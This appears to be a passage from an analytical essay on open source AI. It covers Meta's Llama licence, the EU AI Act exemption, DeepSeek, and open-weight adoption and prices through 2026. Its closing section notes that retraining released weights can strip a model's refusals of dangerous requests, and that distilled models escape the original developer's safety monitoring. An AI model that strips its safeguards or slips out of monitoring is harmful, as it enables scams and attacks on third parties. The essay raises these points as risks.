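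But Asay's remedy for the cloud was stronger copyleft, which would make companies like Amazon publish more code. Llama's licence doesn't require anyone to publish anything. A company that had 600 million users when a model came out can keep its improvements secret, while one that had 800 million must ask Meta's permission to use the model, however much it contributes. The OSAID allows terms that require modified versions to carry the same licence, so Meta could have demanded improvements back if it wanted them. The clauses that disqualify Llama also break rules that the OSI has published since 1998, so Meta can't blame delay.

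MongoDB is a better example of what the cloud dispute could justify, because it wrote its own licence and agreed not to present it as OSI-approved. Google has done something similar with its Gemma models, and O'Grady gave the company credit for calling them open while stating that they don't meet the OSI's definition. The OSI's record on the cloud may justify a company writing its own licence, but it is a poor reason to let the company call the result open source, especially when the licence shuts out the company's largest rivals.

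Common usage may still come to match Meta's. Ashley Williams, a co-founder of the Rust Foundation, argued in The New Stack's *Why Open Source AI Has No Meaning* (2024) that looking after the term includes paying attention to how people use it, and that this part of the work had lapsed.

### The European exemption

Asay discussed the name "open source" as a matter between Meta, the OSI and developers, but by then it also had legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, exempts some open source models from certain requirements, and Maffulli told The Economist that Meta might be "abusing" the term to benefit from this exemption. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, found the theory credible because the Act describes open source licences in its own words and doesn't refer to the OSI's definition. O'Grady pointed out to him that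 Meta had misused the term before the Act, with a custom licence for React in 2017.

The exemption in Article 53(2) covers models whose "free and open-source licence" lets people obtain, use, change and distribute them. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a thread on the OSI's forum, a member of its policy staff wrote that he had been responsible for creating the exemption in an earlier job, when nobody knew what open source AI meant.

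The exemption is fairly narrow. A developer who qualifies does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply it to companies that build on the model or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption, and the Act presumes that risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so that model would probably not qualify under any licence.

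Whether smaller Llama models qualify as open source under the Act depends on their licence. *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), a letter of 10 April to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, raised the issue of how false labels affect enforcement of the Act. In July the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines listing terms that disqualify a licence. One is "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", and the guidelines give the example of a requirement to obtain another licence once monthly active users pass a certain number. The Commission doesn't name Llama, but Meta's licence has this clause, and on this reading no Llama model that carries it qualifies.

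The Commission allows more limits on use than the OSI does. It accepts restrictions that guard against significant risks to safety, security or fundamental rights, provided they are proportionate and don't single out particular users. Meta could probably defend its limits on critical infrastructure on those terms, but it could hardly defend its ban on spam.

The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025, including Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of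 practice* (2025). It must therefore show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from regulators.

The label therefore matters to Meta, even if the paperwork at stake is modest for a company of its size. Developers who use Llama have less to lose. They take on a model provider's duties only if they change the model substantially, which the Commission takes to mean using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. They may even gain, because without the exemption Meta must give documentation to the companies that build on its models.

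European law has not adopted the OSAID either. A company could release a modest-sized model under the MIT licence, keep its training code private, publish only a summary of its data and still qualify for the exemption, although the model would not meet the OSAID.

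## DeepSeek, open weights and what companies adopt (2025 to 2026)

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering it. R1 used the MIT licence, which has no user threshold or list of banned activities, so the objections to Llama's licence did not apply. R1 was also good enough to alarm investors, whose selling temporarily cut the chipmaker Nvidia's value by more than half a trillion dollars (RedMonk, 2026).

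R1 still fell short of the OSI's definition of open source AI. Writing for the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) classed DeepSeek's models as "at best" open weights because the company did not disclose its training data or crucial parts of the training process. Asay nevertheless called the models open source.

### "It stopped being Chinese"

Asay, by then head of developer relations at MongoDB, wrote about DeepSeek for InfoWorld in April 2025. Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement'* reprinted long extracts. He argued that the model "stopped being Chinese the minute it was released on Hugging Face", the main site for sharing AI models. Tens of thousands of developers were already adapting open models like it, and companies such as Perplexity were building them into products. "It's Linux all over again," he wrote, and companies that clung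 to proprietary models, OpenAI above all, were "attempting to dam an ocean". He thought governments could not stop it either, writing that open source "isn't subject to export controls or trade embargoes", a line TechSpot quoted.

One of his main examples was OpenSeek, a project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Its organisers wanted to unite open source developers to build models that would surpass DeepSeek's. They planned to open the whole training process, support chips from companies other than Nvidia, and publish the code and weights under Apache 2.0 and the data under a Creative Commons licence. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one participant thought OpenSeek would meet the OSAID. Another pointed out that it had only just begun training and had no model yet. The US government had meanwhile blacklisted BAAI, which Asay took as a sign that officials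 didn't understand open source. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* later listed BAAI among the institutes putting more effort into tools, evaluation and data platforms. Other developers can use that work, but it is a more modest contribution than a model that surpasses DeepSeek's.

Asay is right about copies of the weights. People all over the world have these files, and the MIT licence lets them share copies, so no government can get them all back. An American company can run R1 on its own servers without sending anything to China, and could keep doing so if DeepSeek shut down.

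DeepSeek decides what data to train its next model on and whether to publish the result. A programmer who improves Linux can submit the change, and if the maintainers accept it, everyone gets it in the next release. A developer who adapts R1 ends up with a separate model, and DeepSeek has no comparable way to combine thousands of such models into its next one. Outsiders who want to take over development need to train their own model. Hugging Face was trying to rebuild R1 when Asay wrote, and Tech Brew's *What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers* (2025) reported that Hugging Face's researchers were still working to fill in the missing data and training details. Asay had made a similar point in July 2022, when he wrote that Facebook's code was of little use to people who lacked Facebook's machines.

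The Linux comparison works better for the ordinary software that DeepSeek published around its models, such as a file system for handling large amounts of data. Outsiders can read, correct and extend these programs. But DeepSeek chose not to publish its full internal system for running models, citing "several challenges".

Some Slashdot readers objected to the claim about nationality. One wrote that the model would stop being Chinese only when somebody produced a version without its pro-government slant. Another replied that anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them to remove it. That is an advantage over a closed model, though somebody has to do the retraining. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* suggests that many adopters haven't been put off either way. This fits Asay's older view that people choose software that works, which can hold even if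 the model is still Chinese.

### A second explanation of Linux

By mid-December 2025 Asay was much less sure that openness would win. In the InfoWorld column *How much will openness matter to AI?*, he called the belief that openness is "an inevitable force of nature" mostly wrong. In a passage that Briefly reprinted under the same title, he wrote that open source wins in the kind of technology that "everyone needs but no one wants to compete on". Google, Facebook and Amazon had nothing to gain from having a better operating system than their competitors, so they shared the cost of Linux and competed on search, social networks and cloud services. He expected something similar in AI, with open models providing a common foundation and companies making their money from safeguards, specialised agents and private data.

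This is hard to reconcile with what Asay had written in April, when he argued that Linux had won "precisely because it captivated developers" and that OpenAI was going against the trend. In December he argued that Linux had won because large companies saw no point in competing over it, and that closed products had a secure place on top. The December argument explains Linux better and is closer to what he wrote in 2013, when he noticed that companies that made their money from advertising could afford to give software away.

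It fits AI models less well, because companies do want to compete on models, and the leading open-weight developers mostly train their own rather than share the cost of one. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* found that leading Chinese companies had come to treat open releases as part of their long-term competitive strategy. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold. Open weights spread here because companies were competing on models, nearly the reverse of the condition Asay set.

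### Why buyers pay more for closed models

The December column appears to draw on *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, a study by two economists, Nagle and Yue (2025). They used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one API, which let them compare prices and usage model by model. Their data covered just under 1% of the market for running language models.

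Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 96% of the revenue, so an average closed token cost about six times as much as an open one. According to MIT Sloan, open models achieved about 90% of the performance of closed ones on release and could soon close the gap. Nagle and Yue estimated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if customers left closed models for open ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Scaled up to the whole market, the savings came to $24.8 billion for 2025.

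Nagle thought most organisations "don't need to be paying six times as much" for a small improvement. Asay argues that they are paying for more than the model. He has long said the same about databases, that customers will pay somebody to make software safe and easy to run. This probably explains much of what large companies do, but less of what Nagle and Yue observed. Developers using OpenRouter still sent most of their tokens to closed models, even though they can switch models easily and often have no direct contract with the model's owner that would provide support or legal protection.

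Benchmarks may also miss things that customers care about. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud. They found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, but that models differ in what they do well as well as in overall quality. A firm that needs reliable code may reasonably pay extra for a model whose average score is no higher. If so, some of the $24.8 billion buys something useful. The figure is also more uncertain because it was scaled up from less than 1% of the market.

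### Hype and adoption

Asay had applied the same view of buyers to AI as a whole. In a 2024 column he wrote that generative AI had entered its "trough of disillusionment", the stage at which people stop expecting a technology to do everything. He said that AI was not going to take readers' jobs or write their code, and that language models "can't reason". He predicted that AI would end up complementing other ways of working, as cloud computing had. He admitted that he had helped to oversell the cloud, and wrote "I was wrong" about his earlier suggestion that serverless computing, in which a customer runs code without managing servers, might displace the standard tools for packaging and running software.

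His evidence on coding was a study of GPT-3.5, whose training data stopped in 2021. On easy programming problems that depended on later information, its success rate fell from 89% to 52%, and on hard ones from 40% to 0.66%. Asay concluded that such systems match patterns and cannot extend what they have learned to new problems. But GPT-3.5 was already old in 2024, and the prediction about code has failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long.

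Asay was right that companies would take time to find uses for AI, though he badly underestimated what it would be able to do. A later InfoWorld article, summarised by daily.dev, cites McKinsey's finding that 88% of companies use AI in at least one part of their business but only a third are scaling it up. The article also puts openings for engineers at a three-year high, up 78%, and attributes companies' slow progress more to governance and poor preparation than to any weakness in the models.

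### Llama loses its lead

At the end of 2024 Asay expected developers to use Llama for as long as it gave them a quick way to build AI applications. But in April 2026 Meta's reorganised AI laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, as closed. The publisher O'Reilly (2026) described it as designed for integration with Meta's products. Developers could keep the Llama models they had, but they had no right to a successor. In September, Mozilla mentioned that "a major US lab returned to open weights" over the summer, though its introduction did not name the lab.

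In December 2025, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) wrote that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or overtaken those from the rest of the world in capability and adoption. RedMonk found that the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 were nearly all Chinese, with Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling among the few exceptions.

Closed models were still slightly ahead overall. On 1 September 2026 they held the top four places on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and open-weight models held the next four. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and estimated that open models lagged by about four months. Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report estimated a lag of two to five months, with open models costing a tenth as much. The price gap depends heavily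 on which models are compared. A million tokens of output cost $4.40 from the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The delay matters mainly for the hardest work. Mozilla says that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but that for tasks of eight to twelve hours customers need a closed model or must wait a few months for an open one. Asay's December theory therefore holds for part of the market, since models for routine work are becoming a commodity but the most capable ones are not. Interconnects made a similar distinction, writing that the closed laboratories had begun by charging for the top end of knowledge work and that the open model economy would take far longer to develop.

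Use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported figures from Vercel, whose gateway routes customers' requests to different models. Open-weight models handled about 11% of the gateway's tokens in April, 29% in June and a record 62% on 22 August. On OpenRouter, where Nagle and Yue had found an open share of 20%, a later count found 69%. Lindy, which sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and said the change saved millions of dollars and improved results on many of its main tasks.

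These shares overstate how much spending has moved to open models. If open models on Vercel's gateway cost a sixth as much per token as closed ones, as they did in Nagle and Yue's data, 62% of the tokens would account for only about 21% of spending. In June only one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production, so a few heavy users may account for much of the growth. Other firms saved money without leaving closed models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that companies were steering employees from the most expensive models to mid-tier closed ones such as Terra and Sonnet.

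Policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban would have left existing copies of the weights on people's computers, as Asay had argued, but law-abiding businesses would have had to stop using them.

### Licence or quality

Asay could reasonably claim that events in 2026 proved him right about Llama. It was a great success in 2023 under a restrictive licence, and it lost ground when better models appeared. Companies then adopted Chinese models, despite the political risk, because the models were good and cheap. None of this suggests that many developers were checking licences against the Open Source Definition.

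DeepSeek's models were stronger than Llama and also came under the MIT licence, so token counts can't show whether developers switched for better answers, fewer conditions or both. Isolating the effect of the licence would require comparing two models of similar quality and price under different terms, or studying a popular model whose owner changed only its terms, as MongoDB did with its database. None of the 2026 figures comes from such a comparison.

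The licence affects the price, so price does not settle the question either. Any company with suitable hardware may host an MIT-licensed model and sell access to it, so a host that charges too much will lose customers to a rival, whereas only the owner and its chosen partners can offer a closed model. Asay made the same argument about software buyers in his 2004 chapter. A customer who picks DeepSeek because it is cheap pays less because of the licence, even if they never read it.

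The same is true of customisation. A business that answers customers by chat can't take eight seconds over every reply, so it may want a small, fast model trained on its own task. To customise a model freely, it generally needs the weights and permission to change them, so "works well" already includes some of what openness provides. Stanford HAI ranked whether a model is open or closed near the top of developers' considerations, alongside performance, which is more weight than Asay gave it in 2023. But most of these benefits come from having the weights under reasonably generous terms, which many Llama users also had, so evidence that companies value open weights doesn't show that they would reject Meta's user threshold.

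Tim O'Reilly, who had told Asay in 2006 that licences were losing their importance, thought in 2026 that people debating AI focused far too much on weights and their licences. He cared more about whether people could easily swap one component for another. Marketplaces like OpenRouter make that possible even between closed models, but they can't give customers a copy to keep if the owner withdraws a model.

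### Misuse of released weights

In his columns on Llama, DeepSeek and openness, Asay appears not to discuss how people might use released weights in ways the model's developers would have forbidden. He usually judges a release by what it does for developers who use it. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, made a similar criticism of the open source movement, arguing that it set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. People harmed by a scam or a cyberattack may be neither users nor developers.

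The omission matters most in the DeepSeek column, because Asay treats the permanence of released weights only as a benefit. If a closed model turns out to help criminals, its owner can change it or cut them off, but DeepSeek can do neither for copies people have already downloaded. The retraining that one Slashdot reader recommended for removing political bias can also remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Asay's December column lists safeguards among the products companies will sell on top of open models, but somebody planning an attack has no reason to buy them.

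IDC (2026) described a related dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model then runs outside the original company's monitoring and safety controls. OpenAI and Anthropic call unauthorised distillation theft and want restrictions on open models made this way. They also have a commercial interest in restricting cheap competitors, and IDC noted that they already control who can use the models being copied. If the accusation is true of a leading open model, its progress depends partly on closed companies continuing to build better models, unlike the self-sustaining movement Asay described in April 2025.
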